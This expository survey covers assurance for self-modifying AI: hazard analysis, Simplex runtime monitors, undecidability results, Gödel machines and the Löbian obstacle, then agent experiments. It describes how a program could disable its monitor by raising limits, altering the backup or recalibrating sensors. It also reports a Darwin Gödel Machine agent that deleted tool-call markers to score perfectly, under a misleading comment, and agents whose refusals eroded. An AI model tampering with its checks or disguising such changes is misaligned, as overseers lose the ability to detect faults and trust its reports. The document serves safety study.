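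The reply is incomplete as a defence of the definition. The prevention condition covers only listed failures, but much of the value of containment comes from stopping failures that aren't on the list. A general entry, such as "any effect outside this basement", fixes this by making any breach a failure, whatever its cause. The definition then covers containment and can still be used to judge what the system does inside. How much to rely on the boundary becomes a practical question, and the boundary must be stronger when people are less confident in the forecast.

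### Finding the paths to failure

Engineers have to find the paths to failure before they can block them. Bloomfield and Rushby define a *hazard* as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Hazard analysis is the search for such circumstances before the system runs. In one common method, HAZOP, engineers apply a list of guidewords to each output, asking what might happen if it is late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding phrases such as "is a lie" or "is biased" for AI.

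The same questions apply to self-modification. If the tank program's new valve setting arrives late, the pump may run for a minute under the old one. If only half the change is applied, the valve may move while the display still shows the old tank. Each answer can lead to a safeguard, which engineers must also analyse because it can fail in its own way.

Parts that work correctly can also cause an accident together. For example, an efficient pump and a program that correctly keeps one tank full could leave a fire hose elsewhere in the building without pressure. Leveson's System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions, including those that involve the people and organisations around a machine.

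Hazard analysis is easier when a system has a specific function. Bloomfield and Rushby note that for a general-purpose system, analysts have to consider every function people might ask of it and every place they might use it. A program that gives itself new functions becomes more like a general-purpose system, and its original hazard list becomes less complete.

Testing alone cannot show that a self-modifying system will keep running without failure. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Passenger aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Evidence about the design helps a great deal. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no faults,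 then after n hours without failure, it is likely to run for another 10n hours without failing. But this reasoning only works if the future is like the past, and a program that rewrites itself every week has at most a week's record in its current form.

Engineers therefore use several layers of protection, an approach called *defence in depth*. A nuclear power station usually has an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range while it runs, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The other two reduce the chance of needing a shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

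Multiplying the failure rates of such layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. In that case, two layers that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody has a feasible way to confirm independence, since some situations are hard for every layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that simultaneous faults are common in components that learn. Self-modification can also link layers, because a program that can rewrite both can disable them at once with a single bad change.

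### Handing over to a simpler controller

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn in an F-16 over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Automatic warnings sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted to the student to recover. At about the instructor's third call, a collision avoidance system took over, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

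This is an example of *runtime assurance*. A monitor watches a system while it runs, and a backup replaces or alters the main controller's commands when they would be unsafe. The main controller can be a person, as in the F-16, or a program that nobody can verify. In the best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, the backup is a complete second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) says Simplex originated about twenty years earlier and argues that such techniques are becoming more important as controllers use machine learning.

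The monitor must hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it has broken no safety rule, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within the *recoverable* states, those from which the backup can always keep it safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the design of this switching rule the key challenge in Simplex. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that designers often add a safety margin based on how fast the system can change between two checks.

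The monitor is especially useful for self-modifying systems because it doesn't rely on assumptions about how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. They add that runtime assurance should supplement some confidence in that controller rather than replace it.

### A pump controller that improves itself

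Suppose the water tank overflows at 100 cm, and a self-improving program sets the pumping rate. As before, the level rises each minute by the current rate, and then the rate can change. The program is rewarded for filling the tank quickly, so it keeps rewriting itself to fill it faster. The backup only lowers the rate by 2 cm per minute, every minute, until the pump stops.

If the rate is 6 when the backup takes over, the water rises by 6, then 4, then 2 cm, a total of 12. For any even rate r, the total is r(r + 2)/4. A state with level h and rate r is therefore recoverable exactly when

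h + r(r + 2)/4 ≤ 100.

The left-hand side is the peak, the highest level the water will reach if the backup takes over now. Every minute, the monitor calculates the peak that would follow from the program's command. If that peak is 100 or less, the command takes effect. Otherwise, the backup acts for that minute. In the table, the program commands a rate of 6 every time.

| Minute | Level (cm) | Rate (cm per minute) | Peak if the monitor accepts the command | Who sets the next rate |
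|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 6 | 86 + 12 = 98 | Program |
| 1 | 86 | 6 | 92 + 12 = 104 | Backup |
| 2 | 92 | 4 | 96 + 12 = 108 | Backup |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 98 + 12 = 110 | Backup |
| 4 | 98 | 0 | 98 + 12 = 110 | Backup |

The water stops at 98 cm. Running the backup for a minute doesn't change this peak. From 86 cm and a rate of 6 the peak is 98 cm, and a minute later, at 92 cm and a rate of 4, it is still 98 cm. Each new state has either passed the monitor's check or come from the backup, so a tank that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. The argument doesn't depend on the program's code, so it holds however the program rewrites that code. We can therefore predict that the tank will not overflow, even though we can't predict the program's next command.

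This changes if the program can modify the safety mechanism. Each time the backup acts, the tank fills more slowly and the program's score falls. A search for better scores may therefore find, without any ill intent, that raising the monitor's limit from 100 to 110 cm helps. The monitor then accepts a peak of 104 cm at minute 1 and 110 cm at minute 2. At minute 3 the level is 98 cm and still rising at 6 cm per minute, so the tank will overflow within the next minute whatever the backup does.

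An intact monitor does not prevent failure if the program can alter the backup. Suppose the program makes the pump slow down more gently, by 1 cm per minute each minute, perhaps to reduce wear. The monitor still switches to the backup at minute 1, as it should, but the water now rises by 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 cm, from 86 to 107 cm, and runs over the rim.

The sensor matters as much as the code. If the program recalibrates the sensor to read 10 cm too low, the effect is the same as raising the limit to 110 cm. If the program switches a valve so that the pump feeds a second tank, the monitor may work perfectly on the first tank while the second overflows.

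The safety argument therefore holds only if the program cannot reach the monitor, its limits, its sensor, the backup or the valves. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the switching module run correctly. *Certified Control* (2021) requires the monitor to be properly isolated and its check to be sufficient for safety. Failure prevention thus depends on a small amount of containment. The program can be allowed to do many things in the world, as long as it cannot touch the parts that check and replace it.

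The backup does not always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance proof that the backup is safe with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands to groups of F-16s, but the aircraft provably avoided collisions. A design like this might allow the backup to improve as well, but the backup still could not be allowed to alter the checks.

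The method is hardest to apply where a guard has to interpret its surroundings. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. A guard that relied on those classifications would have had the same trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a choice between guards without AI, which can be verified but may intervene crudely, and guards that use AI to perceive their surroundings, which cannot offer the same assurance.

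AI agents that write code pose a similar problem. A simple guard can check whether an agent is writing outside its own folder, but judging whether the code is harmful may take another language model, which would need a guard of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such chains, provided they end in something engineers can verify by conventional means.

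## Can the behaviour of a program that rewrites itself be predicted?

The monitor on the water tank worked without anyone having to understand the program that set the pumping rate, because a single number, the water level, measured the danger. For many other systems, someone has to work out what a new version's code will do before it runs to judge whether it is acceptable. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. This result is less restrictive than it seems, but it affects what anyone can promise about a system that keeps changing.

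### Why no checker works for every program

The limits on prediction start with the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Running the program isn't enough to decide this, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

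*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to prove that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm humans. Haider's case against containment relies on this theorem. The proof is a *reduction*, meaning it shows that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the old one.

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it returns "true" exactly when running program R on input D would harm humans.
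2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Run the checker on HaltHarm, with T and I as its input. "True" means that T stops, and "false" means that it never will.

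The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so there can be no such checker.

The same reasoning applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem (1953) covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem applies only to behaviour, not to how a program is written. A checker can easily find out whether a program contains a command to open a valve, but it cannot find out for every program whether that command will ever run.

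Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would therefore require the checker that cannot exist. They accept that approximate methods exist, but conclude that even the best would have an error rate above zero.

A system that proposes its own updates could also exploit whatever checks them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automated gate that accepts or rejects each update. They call the gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Then they construct an update that runs the gate on the update's own code. If the gate accepts the update, the new version works badly, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the new version would have worked well, so the gate isn't complete. A theorem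 of the logician Stephen Kleene ensures that the update can obtain its own code, much as von Neumann's machine carried its own description.

Even a gate that makes random choices can't keep its error rate at one third or less on every update. Having the gate pick one improvement from a list of proposals, instead of judging them all, doesn't help either. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is close to Rice's theorem. Their construction adds a concrete example of a familiar problem, in which a system gets better at passing its test without getting better at its job.

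### What the theorem leaves open

These proofs cover every possible program, but engineers usually care about a particular one, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved that certain operating systems meet their specifications.

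Even small programs can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the search for "busy beavers", simple machines that write the most symbols before they stop. The best machine known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024, collaborators in an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The individual cases could therefore be settled, but it took decades, and the machines were far simpler than any AI system.

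The reduction rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program, but not one that returns either "proved safe" or "don't know". An operator who never runs a program marked "don't know" would be protected from HaltHarm, but would also lose some harmless programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a verifier for such a general system must be either incomplete or inconsistent. An incomplete verifier blocks some useful updates, which someone who cares mainly about safety can accept, while an inconsistent one can certify dangerous updates.

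Limits on running time also help. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can be both sound and complete if it only has to choose from a finite list of proposals and compare how they perform within a fixed number of steps. It runs each candidate for that many steps and compares the scores. The update that runs the gate on itself no longer works, because the gate takes more steps than the update is allowed. But the guarantee covers only what happens before the time limit. Exhaustive checking can also be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A controller with 100 on-off sensors has 2^100 possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof can cover many inputs at once, just as restricting a chess program to a list of legal moves guarantees that it will play legally in every position.

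Designers can make such proofs easier. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building alignment and a guarantee that the system always halts into an AI's architecture, instead of trying to establish them afterwards for an arbitrary model. Halting alone gives little protection, since a pump program can flood the basement and then stop. CSER similarly suggest engineering an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions. They accept that formal verification works for train scheduling, but think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would have to be too general for it.

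CSER's argument is the stronger one for a system with a fixed set of functions, because a hard problem doesn't have to involve arbitrary code. It is weaker for an agent whose job is to write and run new programs, because the assumption that the agent can run almost anything is then nearly accurate. Its designers would have to restrict the code it may write, for example to a language in which every loop has a limit, or keep the parts that matter for safety out of its reach. CSER also warn that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle.

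### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, the rewards it can receive and what its designers know about the environment. Its utility at time t is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, which ends at time T:

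u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)].

The proof searcher produces pairs of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. It can lengthen a proof only through a few fixed instructions that add an axiom or apply a rule of inference, so it cannot insert a false step. It looks for a proof that carrying out the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

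A program left as it is continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now is better than leaving the program as it is therefore also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

In an interview with Serious Science, Schmidhuber argued that the first proof already addresses the risk of a later rewrite doing damage once the proof searcher has been replaced. Utility counts every reward until the end of the machine's life, so the first proof must cover whatever the new program will later do to itself.

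An observer may not be able to predict the machine's next version, but can predict that it will have higher expected utility than the old one would have had. How useful this prediction is depends on the axioms and the rewards. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about the environment rest on assumed prior probabilities, and that even a machine's records of past observations are only as reliable as its memory. If an axiom wrongly states that a valve never sticks, the machine can validly prove that a dangerous rewrite is safe. The rewards can also be wrong. A pump program rewarded for speed but not penalized for overflowing might prove that it should raise the monitor's limit.

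The rule is also very demanding. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. For a system as complicated as a language model, that could exclude nearly all improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later experimental coding agent, uses tests instead of proofs.

### Trusting a successor's reasoning

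A system that relies on proof has particular trouble approving a successor that will do its own reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose a program acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that an action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The program cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because the successor is useful for finding actions that the program would have missed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the program would have to affirm all at once that any judgement its successor might make is correct. The obvious argument for doing so is that the successor will act only on what T proves, and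 that whatever T proves is true.

Unfortunately, T cannot prove the second half of that argument. Let □X mean "T proves X". To trust T about a statement X is to prove □X → X, that is, "if T proves X, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for statements X that it can prove anyway:

1. Suppose T proves □X → X.
2. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → X. In words, S means "if T proves this sentence, then X is true".
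3. If T proves S, it also proves □S → X. And since T can check its own proofs, it proves □S. From these two it proves X. So □S → □X, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. Combining steps 1 and 3 gives □S → X.
5. But that is S. T has now proved S, and can confirm that it has, which gives □S.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves X.

Now let X be "0 = 1". If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove that X is true if T proves X, and by the theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that every possible successor is safe. The problem arises even when the successor is an exact copy, so it doesn't depend on the successor's speed or novelty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes that the program cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it uses now.

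A program can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because stronger axioms can prove that weaker ones are reliable. But each generation then reasons less powerfully than the one before.

Researchers have found several partial ways around this, one of which is to require less than full trust in a successor. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an online forum post, program X accepts a successor Y if it can prove that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Losing could mean letting a tank overflow. By construction, X cannot lose in one step, so neither can Y. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, even if it hands over to Y after the first, so Y cannot lose in two either, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. X never has to prove that all of Y's beliefs are true. The argument does need the axioms to be sound, which an outside reader, rather than X, has to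 assume.

Another remedy gives the program a goal with a time limit, such as keeping the world safe for at least κ steps. A commenter in *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that the program's own reasoning allows that it might be inconsistent after step κ, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts a weaker result, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* shows that the problem becomes manageable if the successor is allowed to reason but not to act. The original program would then have to approve each action, and might lose much of the benefit of a faster successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the logic, using new rules for knowledge and belief that block Löb's argument.

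Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem also doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, built on this with proofs about agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since no powerful agent could plan every response in advance. They also prove a version in which the agent makes one decision at a time, but they have to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "bold and unjustifiable".

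Every method found so far for a system to approve its own successors requires a restriction or a strong assumption. An outside verifier with stronger axioms avoids the obstacle, as long as the system cannot replace it, because it can show that T is trustworthy without having to show the same of itself. This is another reason to isolate the part that does the checking. The obstacle limits the guarantees that a more rigorous design could give, but it explains none of the failures of present-day language-model agents, which don't choose their successors by proof.

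### Keeping the same goals

Accurate reasoning about successors does not help if a system would choose successors with different goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because future versions that share them are more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that this is true only of agents that value the future in a certain way.

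In this model, an agent has a *utility function*, which gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a *policy*, which selects its actions. Any action may also change the utility function or the policy. The agent multiplies each expected score by a discount factor γ once for every step it lies in the future, then adds up the results. A constant score of c is therefore worth c/(1 − γ) in total.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent will average 0.5 per step if it keeps its goal, and that after the change it will play carelessly and average only 0.1 by the old goal.

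| Type of agent | Which goal scores the future? | Which policy does it expect to follow? | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 5 | 10 | It replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 | It is indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | 5 | 1 | It keeps the goal |

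Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its present goals, because it judges a changed successor by those goals and takes into account how that successor would act. The hedonistic agent is the most worrying because in the worst case it becomes what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep running so that it can collect its perfect scores. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself, but it may damage itself by accident because it expects to go on playing as before whatever changes it makes.

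Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original goal. This holds however the agent breaks ties between equally good options. Demski and colleagues' simpler result is that an agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, but it may still do so when modifying itself is as good as not doing so.

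The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess-playing agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. Goals that stay the same can also be a problem. If the designers specified the original goal badly, the agent will resist correction, which matters for human override. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may modify itself so that it stops learning.

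Language-model agents don't usually have an explicit utility function, so these categories fit them only loosely. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, which refused fewer harmful requests after reading its own notes, looks most like the ignorant type. Its procedure for writing notes included no step for predicting how they would affect its refusals.

### How risk builds up over many changes

Suppose each change to a system has a 1% chance of destroying some safety property, such as its refusal to write harmful code. If the chances are independent and nobody restores the property, it survives n changes with probability 0.99^n. That probability is 0.90 after 10 changes, 0.50 after 69, 0.37 after 100 and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

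The probability that the property survives all 100 changes depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. If a single hidden weakness determined all 100 outcomes, that probability would be 0.99. If exactly one of the 100 changes were certain to destroy the property, and nobody knew which, the probability would be zero, even though each change considered separately would still carry a 1% risk.

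The total risk stays bounded if the individual risks shrink fast enough. If the chance of loss halves at each change, the sum is

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ... = 2%.

The property then survives any number of changes with a probability of at least 98%, whether or not the risks are independent. It isn't enough for the risk to shrink with each change. If change n carries a risk of 1%/n, the sum of the risks grows without limit, though very slowly. If the risks are independent, the property has an 87% chance of surviving a million changes but is certain to fail eventually.

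To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p representative tests without a single failure, so each halving of p doubles the number of tests needed.

| Change | Permitted risk | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 10th | 1 in 51,200 | About 154,000 |
| 20th | 1 in 52 million | About 157 million |

Testing alone therefore becomes impractical within about two dozen changes. The developer can slow down, stop, or find evidence that requires fewer trials.

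Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate that screens a system's changes to itself can keep the total risk finite while still accepting useful changes indefinitely. A gate that rejects everything is safe but useless. A gate that classifies changes by their features rejects more safe changes as it becomes stricter, because safe and unsafe changes often look alike. In an example where the features of the two kinds follow overlapping bell curves, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts about 9% of safe ones. If it may accept only one unsafe change in a million, it accepts fewer than one safe change in 10,000, or at most about 87 useful changes over a million proposals.

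A gate that requires proof avoids this trade-off because it can accept some changes with no risk of error, provided its assumptions hold. In the simplest version, engineers first prove a limit on how fast behaviour can vary with the system's settings. For example, if the water peaks 10 cm below the rim and moving a setting by one unit can raise the peak by at most 5 cm, any change of less than two units is safe. Scrivens estimates that such a verifier might accept 500,000 changes where the classifier accepts 87, which presumably means proving that about half of all safe changes are safe. The demonstrations are much more modest. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the guarantee depended on estimated limits, and unconditional proofs covered changes to at most 17,408 parameters.

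A gate also has to measure the property that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, engineers who test a pump controller for an hour could approve a series of versions that each fill the tank slightly faster during the test but wear out the bearings slightly sooner after it. An error budget would not reveal this problem, because every test result is correct.

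*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) spreads an error budget over successive rounds, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* does, and reports an average gain of nearly 25 percentage points on question-answering and programming tasks. It limits a "false evolution rate", modelled on a statistical measure of the share of accepted results that are wrong. Limiting this rate suits performance, because a few bad updates among many good ones do little harm, but it is less suitable for a safety property that a single bad update could destroy.

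The tests can also go out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose updated controller operates outside the assumptions behind its safety guard, or whose revised reset routine no longer returns it to a safe starting position. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for behavioural standards that evaluators can test independently of whatever the system is revising. Otherwise, each change may become riskier while the measured risk stays the same.

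### Arguments that control must fail

Some authors believe that no amount of verification would be enough. Yampolskiy extends the point about strong chess programs to intelligence in general. He argues that no person could predict every decision of a system smarter than any human, because that would require being as smart as the system. This is one of his reasons for thinking that nobody can fully control such a system.

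Someone with a copy of the program and enough time could predict its decision by running it on the same input. This is often impractical, because the prediction may arrive late and the input may be the whole state of the world, but it means that the contradiction applies only to people who lack the copy or the time.

The step from prediction to control is the weakest, because a controller usually needs to predict only whether behaviour will stay within bounds, not each action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start from much the same observation as Yampolskiy but conclude that a theory of trust has to allow for a successor whose actions nobody can foresee, and must establish trust by reasoning about the successor's general properties. They call this the Vingean principle. Yampolskiy could reply that a much smarter system might find ways to cause harm that nobody had thought to rule out. That is a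 serious objection to any particular list of properties, but it doesn't prove that every list will fail, and it is weak where the system has no physical means of causing the harm.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that people cannot control fully autonomous AI in the long run, however intelligent it is and whatever goals it starts with. They have in mind machinery that learns, and that maintains and reproduces its own parts without human help. Their argument has four main premises:

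1. Such machinery keeps changing as it learns, repairs itself and makes new parts.
2. Some changes help the parts that carry them to last or spread, so these changes accumulate even if nobody intended them.
3. Artificial hardware thrives under different physical conditions from those that people need to live.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that these changes have on the surroundings.

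They conclude that the machinery would gradually make the environment better for itself and eventually unliveable for people.

Von Neumann's self-copying machine supports the second premise, since its descendants inherit any error that doesn't stop them from reproducing. The third is plausible, because computers don't need oxygen or food and often work better in dry, cold air. The fourth is the weakest, because a controller doesn't have to follow every effect of a change if it can keep the important quantities within limits, as the tank's monitor does with the water level. Evolution also needs changes that pass from one generation to the next, but digital copying can be extremely accurate. A 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would miss a random copying error about once in 10^77 cases.

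Landry and Ellen reasonably answer that a checksum doesn't cover what the system deliberately learns or how its hardware wears, and that a fully autonomous system also has to maintain the machinery that checks it. Some risk would then remain in every generation, and if that risk never fell below a fixed level, control would eventually fail.

But "sooner or later" can be a very long time. If the risk of failure were an independent one in a billion per generation, the cumulative chance would take about 693 million generations to reach one half. At 1% per generation, it would take about 69. The argument includes no estimate of the rate, so we can't tell from it whether failure is likely within decades or only after the human species has died out. The argument also applies only if people have stopped maintaining the machinery. If they still make a part it needs, they can stop supplying that part.

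## What have self-modifying AI agents done in experiments?

Since 2025, researchers have tested language-model agents that change their own code, memory, tools or weights. Many got better at their tasks. Several also became less safe, which the researchers usually learned from tests they ran after the change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

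1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature that might help, and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
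4. The new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. The system discards the rest.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. One agent gave itself an editing tool that replaces a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and another learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The improvements also carried over to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

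On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, up from 14% for the first agent. On the full benchmark, it scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, probably because the search kept the agent with the highest score, which was partly due to luck.

A proof would have covered everything the new version would ever do, as long as the axioms were true. A test on 60 tasks covers only a small sample of one skill. Its scores are also noisy: if an agent's real success rate is 50%, chance alone typically moves its score by six or seven percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't require a new agent to be better than its parent. At rounds 4 and 56, agents in the line that led to the best one scored worse than their parents, and only their descendants scored higher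 than those parents. When Zhang and colleagues tried keeping only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder to find.

The agents could edit their own Python code, including their prompts, their tools and the order in which they worked. They could not change the weights of the underlying model, the rules for choosing parents or the management of the archive. Everything ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with a strict time limit. The paper describes the limit on what the agents could change in two ways. Its safety discussion confines the changes to the agent's own code, while its ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses", the programs that run the tests. The difference matters because an agent that can edit its own tests, like a pump program that can raise the monitor's limit, can change the check placed on it.

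### Raising the score without solving the problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, for example reporting that all tests had passed when it had run none.

To catch this, the researchers had the agent's program write special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. If the model produced those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 point for not imitating tool calls, and up to 2 if it also used real tools every time it called the model.

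One agent, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67 with real improvements, such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them. A comment in the new code described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", so a hurried reviewer could easily mistake it for tidying up.

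The agents couldn't see the checking functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues had found that this kind of cheating, which they call objective hacking, was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions didn't prevent it, because the check relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. The tank monitor has the same weakness if the pump program can recalibrate the monitor's sensor. Recording tool calls in the sandbox, outside the agent's code, would have prevented this way of cheating.

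Some other systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version before building on it, but an agent that changes a tool and then uses it in the same task leaves little opportunity for anyone to test the change first.

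### How safety changes as agents learn

Coding benchmarks don't test whether an improved agent still refuses harmful requests. Shao and colleagues measured this in agents whose weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows) had changed. One was the coding agent that refused fewer harmful requests after reading its own notes.

| What changed | What Shao and colleagues measured | Before | After | With a mitigation |
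|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a small model trained on its own tasks | Responses judged safe | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of agents in sales, service, medicine and finance | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow of a coding system | Harmful code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

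The harm an agent does depends on how often its attacks succeed as well as how often it refuses. The coding agent with notes failed to refuse 45.6% of the requests, but its attacks succeeded in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. When it neither refused nor succeeded, it presumably didn't produce what the request had asked for.

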